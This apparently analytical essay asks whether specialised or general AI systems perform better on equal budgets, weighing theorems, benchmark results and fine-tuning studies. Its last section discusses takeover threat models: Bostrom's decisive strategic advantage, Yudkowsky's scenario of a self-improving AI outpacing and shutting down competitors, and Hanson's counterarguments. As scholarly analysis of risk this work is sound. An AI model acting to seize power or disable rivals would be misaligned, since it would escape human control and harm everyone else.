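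Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms do equally well on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces another problem in the set. The six arrangements do not meet this condition, because shuffling "coin, coin, empty" can produce "coin, empty, coin", which is not one of the six. They also report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet it.

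A similar theorem says that any method of learning from examples gets 50% of unseen cases right, averaged over every possible way of sorting things into two classes. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of these possible problems have no pattern to learn. They measure how much pattern data contain by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most one random string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits, while real data usually compress a great deal. They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data about subjects such as advertisement clicks and airline delays, and the networks learned from them even though the tables have no spatial structure.

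Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that such replies refute the theorems. He never claimed that all problems are equally likely, and knowing that they aren't is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the problems it is given, so its defenders have to say what those problems are like. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) does this by giving more weight to simpler problems, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. Wolpert answers that such proofs merely assume a preference for simplicity. He is right that they assume it, but the assumption is mild, and he himself observes that nobody disputes the similar assumption behind testing theories on new data.

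This gives premise 4 little support. A system that excels at both chess and medicine must do badly on some other problems, but those could all be patternless problems that nobody wants solved. The theorems also leave out budgets and apply to specialists and generalists alike.

When the world does have patterns, a general method can perform almost as well as a specialised one. Yudkowsky gives an example in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, his research institute. Chollet, an AI researcher, had cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky compares a specialised rule, which always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads, with a more general one devised by the mathematician Laplace. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2).

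Suppose we use each rule to guess 200 flips, always picking the side the rule considers more likely. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the specialised rule makes 54 mistakes on average and Laplace's rule makes about 55. If the coin lands heads only 7% of the time, the specialised rule makes 186 mistakes and Laplace's rule about 15. In the first case, the general rule makes only about one extra mistake because it has just one quantity to learn. A system that has to learn millions of quantities needs far more data, and then the budget starts to matter.

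### One budget, several tasks

The claim that breadth reduces skill when the budget is fixed has better support. One reason is that tasks can conflict. A neural network learns by adjusting numbers called parameters to reduce its errors. A model with one parameter, w, might have an error of (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. If it trains only on task A, it settles at w = 1 and has no error on that task. If it trains equally on both, it settles at w = 0, with an error of 1 on each. Researchers call this harm negative transfer.

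If the best value of w for task B is instead 0.8, the shared model settles at 0.9 and its error is only 0.01 on each task. A second parameter would remove that remaining error, provided the model could distinguish the tasks. So the harm depends on how much the tasks' best parameter values differ and on how much capacity the model has.

The tasks also have to share the training. Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training examples, and the error rate on task A is one divided by the square root of the number of useful examples. If the developer replaces some examples of A with examples of B, the result depends on how much each of these teaches about A:

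| Training | Error on A when examples of A are plentiful and half the training is on B | Error on A when only 2,000 examples of A exist and the rest of the training is on B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Related tasks: an example of B is worth 0.6 examples of A | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Unrelated tasks: an example of B is worth nothing | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Conflicting tasks: an example of B cancels half an example of A | 2.0% | More than 2.2% |

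With a fixed training budget, training a system on one task alone makes it best at that task only while useful examples of the task remain. While they are plentiful, adding even a related task lowers the system's skill at the first, because each related example takes the place of a more useful one. Once they run out, training on the related task cuts the error on the first almost in half.

Language models face this choice when developers add languages. *ATLAS* (2025) models the effect with mixtures of 4 to 50 languages. Let N be the number of parameters, K the number of languages, and D the amount of training text in the language of interest. The model's error on that language then includes two terms:

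a × K^φ / N^α + b × K^ψ / D^β

The first term reflects limited capacity and the second limited data. A negative ψ means other languages help. But if a fixed amount of text, T, is split equally among K languages, then D = T/K, and the data term becomes b × K^(ψ + β) / T^β. Adding languages then reduces this term only if ψ is below −β, because the other languages must help enough to offset the text they displace. With an illustrative β of 0.3, going from one language to ten doubles the data term if ψ is 0, raises it by 26% if ψ is −0.2, and lowers it by 21% if ψ is −0.4.

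Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, conjecture a much stricter law:

R × C ≤ f(B)

Here R is a model's reliability within a domain, C is its coverage of domains, and f(B) is a limit that rises with the computing budget. If a budget allowed at most 90% reliability across ten domains, it would allow at most 45% across twenty. That drop seems far too large for domains that overlap. Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that the conjecture has no formal proof. They also argue that specialists gain more as their domain narrows, but they assume that domains are sufficiently independent, which is the case most favourable to specialists.

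### Specialist species

Biology seems to offer separate support for specialisation. Koalas can live on eucalyptus leaves that would poison most mammals, but on little else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) cites ecologists who hold that a generalist has traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. Natural selection therefore tends to favour organisms that closely fit local conditions. Goldfeder and colleagues expect competition to favour specialised AI systems in the same way, as customers drop systems that do worse in the domains they care about.

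However, many of the trade-offs in animals come from having a body. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, gives examples: a larger brain would need more energy, give off more heat and have trouble fitting through the birth canal, and much smaller neurons would fire at random. Data centres also have limits on energy and heat, but their owners can build bigger ones. An AI system might also switch its abilities on and off to suit the task, which people can do only to a small extent.

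The analogy also leaves out a difference in how species and AI models get resources. A koala can't use the success of other species to grow a larger digestive system, but a company can spend what it earns from one use of a model on improving the model for another.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, mainly criticize the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many AI companies have made their goal. They argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way, and that AI doesn't need to be general to be extremely useful. They also find no agreement on what AGI means, and reject each existing definition as infeasible, inconsistent or impossible to assess.

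They propose that researchers aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead. Such a system could adapt to exceed humans at any task people can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills, rather than by how many it already has.

Their argument for specialisation can be set out in four steps:

Premise 1: Resources are finite, so a system that spread them over infinitely many tasks would have almost nothing left for each.

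Premise 2: Tasks can compete for a model's capacity and send it conflicting training signals.

A system that concentrates on one task can usually improve more at that task than one that must also cover unrelated tasks.

Conclusion: For important work such as science and medicine, developers should build the strongest specialists they can and combine them where necessary.

Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think it highly unlikely that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would do either task as well as a system specialized for it.

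Premise 1 is true but proves little, because a developer who wants a system for a thousand useful tasks is not spreading resources over infinitely many. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to premise 2, since training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure. The step to premise 3 also assumes a fixed budget, and a general system with a much larger budget could still be better at the task than a specialized one.

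They also make an exception for a general system that "internally recovers specialization", which might match the specialist. Many language models already do something like this by sending different inputs to different subsets of their parameters. But this exception removes most of the support premise 4 needs, because to a customer or a rival, one product that is superb at both proteins and laundry is a generalist, whatever its internal structure.

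The proposed goal also requires a lot of generality. A system that can quickly learn to beat people at any task can be used for a very wide range of tasks, even if it has few skills at any one time. Its owner could train one copy to work on proteins and another to do laundry, and would then have both skills even though each copy was a specialist.

In a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun called the models that work well for proteins "really specialized" but mentioned a hope that more generic ones will come. He doesn't seem to think that specialized models must always do better.

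### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

LeCun had already started a public argument about this in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he made that remark on a podcast. He said that people are under the illusion that their intelligence is general. He gave the example of chess, saying that humans are terrible at it compared with machines because they don't have enough memory to search the possible moves.

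Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, and nobody claims humans can do this. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that human brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, or idealised computers, and so could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also thought it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

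Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's argument is weak evidence about performance because it relies on the condition "with enough time". A person carrying out a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper, at one step per second, would need almost 32 years to match one second of work by a processor that runs a billion steps a second. Kelly makes the same objection to arguments from Turing machines. On the other hand, LeCun's side compares human abilities with all possible problems, and the no-free-lunch debate showed that nearly all of these are patternless and useless.

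The two men agree on more than their language suggests. Both accept that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that people can learn a wide range of remarkable things. The remaining dispute is largely about whether to call that range general. If generality is a matter of degree, humans are much more general than a chess program, though not universal. Their weakness at chess shows only that a specialist can sometimes beat a generalist.

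### A formula for generality and accuracy

Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, put the trade-off into a formula that separates the effect of breadth from the effect of budget:

S = 1 − (A^α + G^α)^β

A is accuracy, G is generality and S is simplicity. A lower S means that the developers have put more technical and organisational complexity into the system, even if it remains easy to use. Solving for accuracy gives

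A = ((1 − S)^(1/β) − G^α)^(1/α)

For a given S, this describes a curve along which accuracy falls as generality rises. Hasan and colleagues say that α sets how sharply accuracy drops near the extremes and that β controls how far the curve bows outward. Strictly, at a fixed S, β changes only the size of the curve, while α sets its shape. If α is 2 and β is 1, the curve is a quarter of a circle:

| Generality | Accuracy of a simpler system (S = 0.5) | Accuracy of a more complex system (S = 0.1) |
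|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

Added complexity moves the whole curve outward. A complex system with a generality of 0.6 then has an accuracy of 0.73, so it beats a simpler specialist with a generality of 0.1 on both measures. Hasan and colleagues see this pattern in GPT-4, which overtook a smaller model that Bloomberg had trained for finance. But a specialist as complex as the general system would have an accuracy of 0.94. Whether the best system is a specialist therefore depends on whether anyone builds a system that complex for a single task.

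The formula is illustrative, since Hasan and colleagues did not estimate α or β from data. It also assumes that breadth reduces accuracy at any fixed level of complexity, so it can't be evidence for that claim.

### How breadth can raise peak skill

The opposing case is that learning one task often improves performance at another. Many tasks draw on the same abilities, such as planning and abstraction, and practice at one task can strengthen them. A narrow task may have too few examples, or too little variety among them, to develop these abilities fully. If so, a system trained only on that task will be worse at it than one trained more broadly.

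Human abilities give some support to the view that excellence at one task need not cost breadth. *There are no free lunches* points out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if abilities competed, as Hoel suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* defends the concept of intelligence on similar grounds. People can sensibly call the boxer Mike Tyson stronger than someone's grandmother because different feats of strength tend to go together.

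But abilities can be positively correlated across people even when they compete for resources within each person. People who spend more on housing also tend to spend more on cars because some people have more money, even though money spent on one can't be spent on the other. Similarly, some brains may have more resources for every task. The correlation is evidence against a trade-off large enough to outweigh all other differences between people, but it doesn't prove that practice at one task improves another.

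Kelly objects that intelligence has no single scale. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a squirrel, and a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. This is a good objection to a single ranking of minds, but it is less damaging to the case for breadth, which requires only that the tasks people care about overlap.

The history of AI offers more direct evidence. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers replaced separate hand-designed methods for images and text with neural networks, until one type of network could handle both. A general method can therefore win, but the system it produces may still be narrow. AlphaGo Zero, for example, had a simpler design than the original AlphaGo and no ready-made knowledge of Go strategy. It taught itself to play far better than any human in three days, but it played only Go. Goldfeder and colleagues also separate the method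 from the system when they predict that developers will need to know less and less about proteins but will still gain from concentrating on them.

The strongest argument for broad systems is that money spent on one task can also improve performance on others. Suppose each of a hundred tasks attracts $1 million of investment. A specialist can spend $1 million on its task, while the developer of a general system can spend $100 million in total. If the tasks have nothing in common, that is still $1 million per task, so the general developer has no advantage. But if just 1% of the spending on each task also helps every other task, each task gains the equivalent of another $990,000, almost doubling its budget. If the tasks interfere with one another, the same calculation favors specialists. A specialist can also overcome the general developer's advantage if somebody values its task enough to spend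 far more than $1 million on it.

The balance should therefore differ from task to task. A chess program can produce unlimited examples by playing against itself, and it would learn little about endgames from studying law. A system searching for software flaws has fewer examples of serious ones to learn from, and it has to read documentation, work out what the programmers intended and plan attacks with many steps. If the case for breadth is right, general systems should overtake specialists sooner in open-ended work like this than in closed games like chess.

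## What measured systems show about specialists and generalists

In chess, a closed game, small specialised programs still beat the best general models. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several systems play 32 games each against engines of varying strength. On the chess site Lichess's rating scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071. A Leela Chess Zero network that chooses moves without searching ahead rates 2987, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026). By the Elo formula, that network would take about 99% of the points against Gemini.

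The specialist also needs far less computation. A neural network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each item it processes. Leela's network has 240 million parameters and processes 64 squares, so a move takes about 31 billion operations. If a general model uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a piece of a word) and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it moves, it needs about 65,000 times as many operations.

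Engines that search ahead are even stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish a rating of 3652 and the full Leela program 3444, though on a separate scale for computers.

The general models are improving, though. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), o3 was the only language model tested that played better than the average chess.com user. Bhaskar and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the current gap may be smaller.

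Queen is a hybrid that connects Leela's network to a small general language model. It rates 2697 and can explain its moves. An early version rated 1782 with the network but lost all 32 games when it received a written description of the board instead, so Queen's skill depends heavily on the network. Novaknown's headline figure of 514 comes from that test and should be compared with 1782, not 2697. Queen plays 290 points below the network alone, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

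A general system can also write a specialised one. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) rates chess programs written by coding agents at up to about 2096, on yet another rating scale. An agent with internet access could also download Stockfish, so although the best chess player is still a specialist, the owner of a general model can easily use one.

### Proteins and weather

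AlphaFold 2, a version of the protein specialist that Goldfeder and colleagues cite, easily won an international prediction contest in 2020 with only about 93 million parameters. But its rivals were other specialised methods, and Goldfeder and colleagues report no comparison with a general system with the same budget. Its success shows that a narrow system can be excellent, but it doesn't show that broader training would have made it worse.

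Weather forecasting allows a comparison between a narrower and a broader AI system, although both are specialists compared with a language model. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, with 37 million parameters, beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Microsoft then trained Aurora on many kinds of atmospheric data and adapted it to weather, air pollution and ocean waves. Aurora did better than GraphCast on most measures, but it also had 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many. This shows that a broader system can outperform a narrower one when it is also much larger.

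### Where general models overtook specialists

According to Hasan and colleagues, BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's 50-billion-parameter finance model, beat general models such as GPT-3 at financial tasks, but GPT-4 later overtook it. By outside estimates, OpenAI used roughly a hundred times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as Bloomberg used for its model. Nobody knows how a finance model trained with as much computing power as GPT-4 would have done.

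In February 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of specialised and general models in competitive programming. It had adapted its general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics by training it further on programming and adding hand-written strategies for choosing among thousands of candidate programs. This specialised version, o1-ioi, scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. A later general model, o3, scored 396 under the same limit without the hand-written strategies, enough for a gold medal. It had learned by itself to write a slow but simple program to check the answers of a fast one.

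The same comparison shows that specialising helped. On the contest site Codeforces, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and the strategies raised it to 2214. The newer general model, o3, then reached 2724. OpenAI did not test o3 with the same specialised treatment, which might have raised its rating further.

Mathematics followed a similar course. In July 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, general reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, working in ordinary language and within the human contestants' time limit. Google had, however, prepared its model with a collection of worked solutions and some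 hints about olympiad problems.

By 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a reported score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The model can also design circuit boards and fill in tax forms.

| Task | Specialised system | General system | Leader | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2026 | Leela's network, rated 2987 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 2201 | Specialised | General |
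| Financial text, 2023 | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | General | General |
| Programming olympiad, 2025 | o1-ioi, 213 points | o3, 396 points | General | Probably general |
| Mathematical olympiads, 2024 and 2025 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 28 points | OpenAI's and Google's models, 35 points each | General | Not published |

These cases show that the best system at a task is not always a specialist. They give little evidence about whether breadth reduces skill when budgets are equal, because we don't know that the budgets were equal in any of them. Chess comes closest to answering that question, since a far smaller specialist wins there.

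### The price of another language

Language data allow a much fairer test, because researchers can train models of the same size on one language or on several. *ATLAS* reports 774 training runs on models with between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. One set of results measures how much a second language helps or hurts the first. Researchers train a model on 42 billion tokens of one language, then find how many tokens, T, a model trained half on that language and half on another needs to do equally well. The score is

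transfer score = 2 − T / (42 billion)

At a score of 0, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, so the second language neither helps nor hurts. A positive score means the second language helps, but the score would have to reach 1 for the bilingual model to match the monolingual model on the same total amount of text.

The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. According to the formula, the bilingual model then needs about 12% and 20% more text in the first language, respectively, in addition to all the text in the second. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan did help each other, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language in the study.

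*ATLAS* also estimates that doubling the number of languages while keeping the quality in each constant takes about 1.18 times as many parameters and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 17% less text of its own, because text in the other languages partly makes up the difference.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so it rises by a factor of 1.18 × 1.66, or 1.96. Two separate models, each covering half of the languages, would take twice the training compute of one. Combining them therefore saves only about 2% of the training compute, and the combined model takes 18% more compute to run than each separate model.

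This is good evidence that breadth lowers performance on a fixed budget. In the formula given earlier for training on several languages, ψ is about −0.27β by these figures, much weaker than the −β needed to make up for splitting a fixed amount of text among the languages.

The loss from adding languages varies, however. It was largest for English, which gains less from other languages than they gain from it. Hindi and Swahili have so little text that a model trained on only one of them soon has to repeat the same text, with diminishing returns. The loss also shrank in larger models, so a developer with a big enough budget may hardly notice it.

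Languages may not be typical of tasks in general. Two languages share much of their subject matter, while chess and medicine share almost nothing, so combining unrelated skills in one system could hurt performance more than combining languages.

### Skills lost in fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on one task. The model's size stays the same, so a loss of other skills seems to directly measure the trade-off between specialization and breadth. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 models before and after fine-tuning. The models' scores for general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 percentage points.

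| Extra training | Result on the trained skill | Result on another skill |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Contest problems solved: 11.3% to 56.0% | Following instructions: 71.3% to 52.7% |
| Programming | Problems solved: 20.1% to 55.5% | Answering questions in a conversation: 95.9% to 62.2% |
| Estimating nutrition | Average error: 35.3 to 16.4 | Recognising that a message is not about food: 98.8% to 22.6% |

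One nutrition model, asked about "Hello, world!", replied with an amount of carbohydrate. A model can give this answer out of a new habit even if it still understands language. *HyperRepair* (2026) cites several analyses suggesting that some declines after fine-tuning affect how a model uses its knowledge, while the knowledge remains.

Other kinds of extra training do less harm. *CapTrack* (2026) found that tool use stayed mostly stable, with losses of 5% to 7% in some models. Losses differed among model families, and larger models did not always lose less. Limited model capacity therefore can't explain all of the large losses that Tang and colleagues measured. A developer who mixed general examples into the extra training might have kept more of the old skills but taught the new one somewhat less well.

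Tang and colleagues recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability and kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning, without further training. They asked the fine-tuned model a question, then gave its answer to the original model, which wrote the final reply. A severe trade-off in the fine-tuned model may matter very little to someone who can run both.

Even a small specialist can improve a generalist's answers. When Tang and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 Flash the answers of a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, Gemini's average error in estimating nutrition fell from 17.44 to 14.08, which was lower than either model's error alone.

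### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compares how different benchmarks (standard tests) rank the same models. The median correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is almost as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79).

As with people's spending on housing and cars, this is compatible with a strict trade-off. Suppose each developer has a budget to divide between mathematics and writing, and every unit spent adds a point of skill. Two small developers have 10 units each, and two large ones have 100. In each pair, one spends 60% on mathematics and the other spends 60% on writing:

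| Developer | Mathematics | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Small, prefers mathematics | 6 | 4 |
| Small, prefers writing | 4 | 6 |
| Large, prefers mathematics | 60 | 40 |
| Large, prefers writing | 40 | 60 |

Each developer gives up a point in one skill for every point gained in the other. Even so, the correlation between the two skills across the four models is 0.82, because developers with larger budgets can reach higher scores on both.

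Real models differ in budget at least as much as these do. Epoch AI warns that benchmark correlations depend heavily on the range of release dates and training budgets among the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which the main underlying ability correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so comparisons across sizes show little about what a developer gives up at a fixed size.

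Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the pattern. One deep ability may underlie all the tests, so that improving it improves everything. Or the skills may be separate, and developers may invest in all of them at once because customers want them all. The article slightly favors the second explanation. After overall capability, the next clearest pattern in its data, though only borderline significant, was that Claude models did well on tasks requiring many actions but less well on vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

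### Removing overall capability

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for trade-offs that the general rise in scores might hide. In 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one common factor explained 90% of the variation. After he removed the effect of release date, it still explained 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. Newer models being better at everything therefore only partly explains why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

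Krakauer then removed the common factor itself. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that, once general ability is accounted for, models trade off one skill against another, such as gaining in knowledge but losing in coding.

This conclusion is much weaker than it looks, because the calculation almost guarantees a negative average correlation. Krakauer's common factor gave the five tests nearly equal weight, so removing it has almost the same effect as subtracting each model's own average from its five scores. After that subtraction, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test has to be below it on at least one other. If the remainders vary equally across tests, their average correlation must be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, whether or not any developer traded one skill for another.

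Some individual pairs had much more negative correlations than that, the lowest being −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science. But strong models had nearly reached the maximum score in arithmetic, so further progress could show up only in science. Krakauer's significance test found no reliable second factor.

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a better method on 45 models and 13 tasks. For each pair of tasks, it measured a model's general ability by its average score on the other tasks, so what was left of the scores after removing general ability did not have to add up to zero. Removing general ability lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.66 to 0.09. The remaining correlation averaged 0.38 for pairs of tasks that draw on the same kind of ability and 0.07 for other pairs.

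Those results suggest that performance on most of the tasks was nearly independent after controlling for overall ability. This is evidence against a strong general trade-off among them, but all of the tasks involved reading documents. Models with equal overall ability may also have had different budgets, since one developer may get the same ability for half the money. To test for a trade-off directly, researchers would have to train many models on the same budget with different mixtures of tasks, as *ATLAS* did for languages.

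### Groups of specialists and generalists

A group could get breadth from its members' different specialities even if none of them is a generalist. In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) tested groups of 2 to 16 simulated agents on 30 mathematical problems. Every group had 32 numbers to adjust, divided equally among its members, so larger groups did not get more computing resources.

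In this study, unusually, a "specialist" is an agent that can interpret the actions of few other agents, and a "generalist" is one that can interpret those of many. All the agents use the same search method equally well, so the study measures the value of understanding other agents. It doesn't show whether learning a second skill weakens the first.

The better kind of group depended on how far each agent could search in one step:

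| Share of the range an agent can search per step | Score of complete specialists | Score of complete generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in either direction | 0.956 | 0.896 |
| 1% in either direction | 0.937 | 0.873 |
| 0.1% in either direction | 0.628 | 0.674 |

An agent that takes more colleagues into account has more information but a more complicated problem to solve. The complication outweighs the information when agents search widely, but when they take very short steps, the information helps them find the right direction. At the middle setting, the specialists scored higher but took 76 steps to settle on an answer, compared with 59 for the generalists.

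The type of task also mattered. Generalists did better when agents had to coordinate their choices, while specialists with a few generalists as mediators did better when goals conflicted. These agents were simple search programs, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But Meluso and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that either kind of group is always better, even with equal resources.

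### Which claims survive

So far, no system is the best at everything. Gemini loses to a tiny chess network, and the leading general models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, on Epoch AI's scales, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. But a three-point gap between two very broad systems is not a severe penalty for breadth.

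On a fixed budget, breadth tends to lower peak skill. The language experiments are the strongest evidence for this. Fine-tuning results also support it, but they probably make the tradeoff look larger than it is. The main exception is a task with too few examples of its own, where training on related tasks can improve the best result.

General models overtook specialists in finance, competitive programming and mathematics, probably with larger budgets in most cases, so the best system at a task is not always a specialist. Premise 4 is therefore a reasonable guide when two developers have similar resources, but not when one can spend a hundred times as much as the other.

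## Whether a narrow lead could become power over everyone else

A company whose system leads at one task may want power well beyond that task. It would have a decisive advantage if it could defeat all its opponents combined. Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world.

A narrow lead would have to pass through four steps to get that far.

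Step 1: The task matters strategically.

Step 2: The lead lasts or grows, instead of fading as rivals catch up.

Step 3: The weaker side cannot pool its strength to match the leader.

Step 4: The leader converts its gains into other kinds of power, such as money or weapons, before others respond.

If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is 41%. So someone can consider every step likely and still expect the whole sequence to fail. Disaster could also happen in other ways. For example, an attacker could destroy most of civilisation and itself without ever dominating anyone.

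### Tasks that matter

AlphaGo's overwhelming lead in Go gave Google DeepMind no power over anyone, and the same would be true of a lead in most narrow tasks. Bostrom lists six abilities that would matter much more: improving AI systems, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing wealth.

In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman objected in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that several of these are jobs for engineers and scientists, who rarely run companies or countries. A system could excel at hacking and still take orders. The objection therefore offers some reassurance that the system itself would not take power, but very little that the owner giving it orders would not.

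Hacking is probably the best example of a narrow task with strategic value, because a lead in it could let a country or company read a rival's plans or disable the rival's equipment. But a software flaw loses its value once somebody fixes it, and a rival with a slightly worse system may find the same flaw. A lead in AI research would be worth more, since it could improve performance at everything else, but AI research is hardly a narrow task.

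### Whether the lead lasts

Yudkowsky explains that even if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't keep pulling further ahead, because knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because the human genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

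Yudkowsky describes two extreme ways that AI might develop. In the first, a few secretive projects build systems so different that they can't exchange improvements. One system learns to improve itself, and its seven-day lead grows until the system can shut down its nearest competitor. In the second, many similar systems trade improvements, because each earns more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. Nobody solves 90% of an important problem before somebody else has solved 88%. Yudkowsky leans towards the first, mainly because he expects self-improvement to bring very large returns.

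How much a seven-day lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, the leader is about 4.5% ahead. If it doubles every week, the leader is twice as capable as its rival, and if it doubles every day, the leader is 128 times as capable. At any constant doubling time, the ratio between the two stays the same. Yudkowsky's first scenario therefore requires progress to speed up enormously, or the leader to improve faster than its rival.

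The economist Robin Hanson debated this with Yudkowsky in 2011. In *Debating Yudkowsky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he traces their disagreement to whether large, powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. If they do, one team might build an AI around the first, use it to find the next, and within weeks have a system that knows more than the rest of the world. Hanson thinks such insights are rare. He expects future systems to get their abilities mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing resources, with better designs adding little.

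His evidence comes partly from economic history, where most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. Farming and industry were the most disruptive changes in human history, yet even with these, those who adopted them second still gained a lot. He also cites Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, the AI program whose design Yudkowsky most respected. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AI's main obstacle was a lack of knowledge, since a system that knows more can learn faster.

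Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees can't work as scientists, which suggests that human brains have some powerful feature that theirs lack. Hanson replied that people with low IQs can't do top-level science either, and there is little reason to think their brains have a different design. His reply weakens the inference from failing at science to lacking a feature, but it doesn't show that chimpanzee and human brains have the same design.

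Later developments have partly supported both men. Language models owe much of their ability to large amounts of text and computing power, as Hanson expected. But they learn from that text using one general design, the transformer, whereas Lenat's project to enter knowledge into a computer by hand never produced a fast learner. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their rivals soon built on it. So there was a powerful insight, but it didn't remain exclusive to its discoverers, which is what matters for the second step.

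A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that a leader might not need a single great insight. If the best human researcher has H insights a week, the first AI researcher to surpass all humans might have 10H or 100H. But if the field has 10,000 other researchers who average 0.1H each, they produce 1,000H between them, and one machine at 10H adds only 1%. Its owner could overtake the field through numbers as well as quality of thought, by running more than a hundred copies that don't all make the same discoveries.

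So far, software security fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's, because Mythos's lead in finding flaws seems to have been brief. Someone whose system is months ahead can still do damage with it, but has to act quickly.

### Whether the others can combine

Barak and Edelman point out that humans opposing a powerful AI system would have AI systems of their own. Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive but AI engineers and advisers. If most of the benefit of AI comes from the engineers, the second company loses very little by having a human chief executive.

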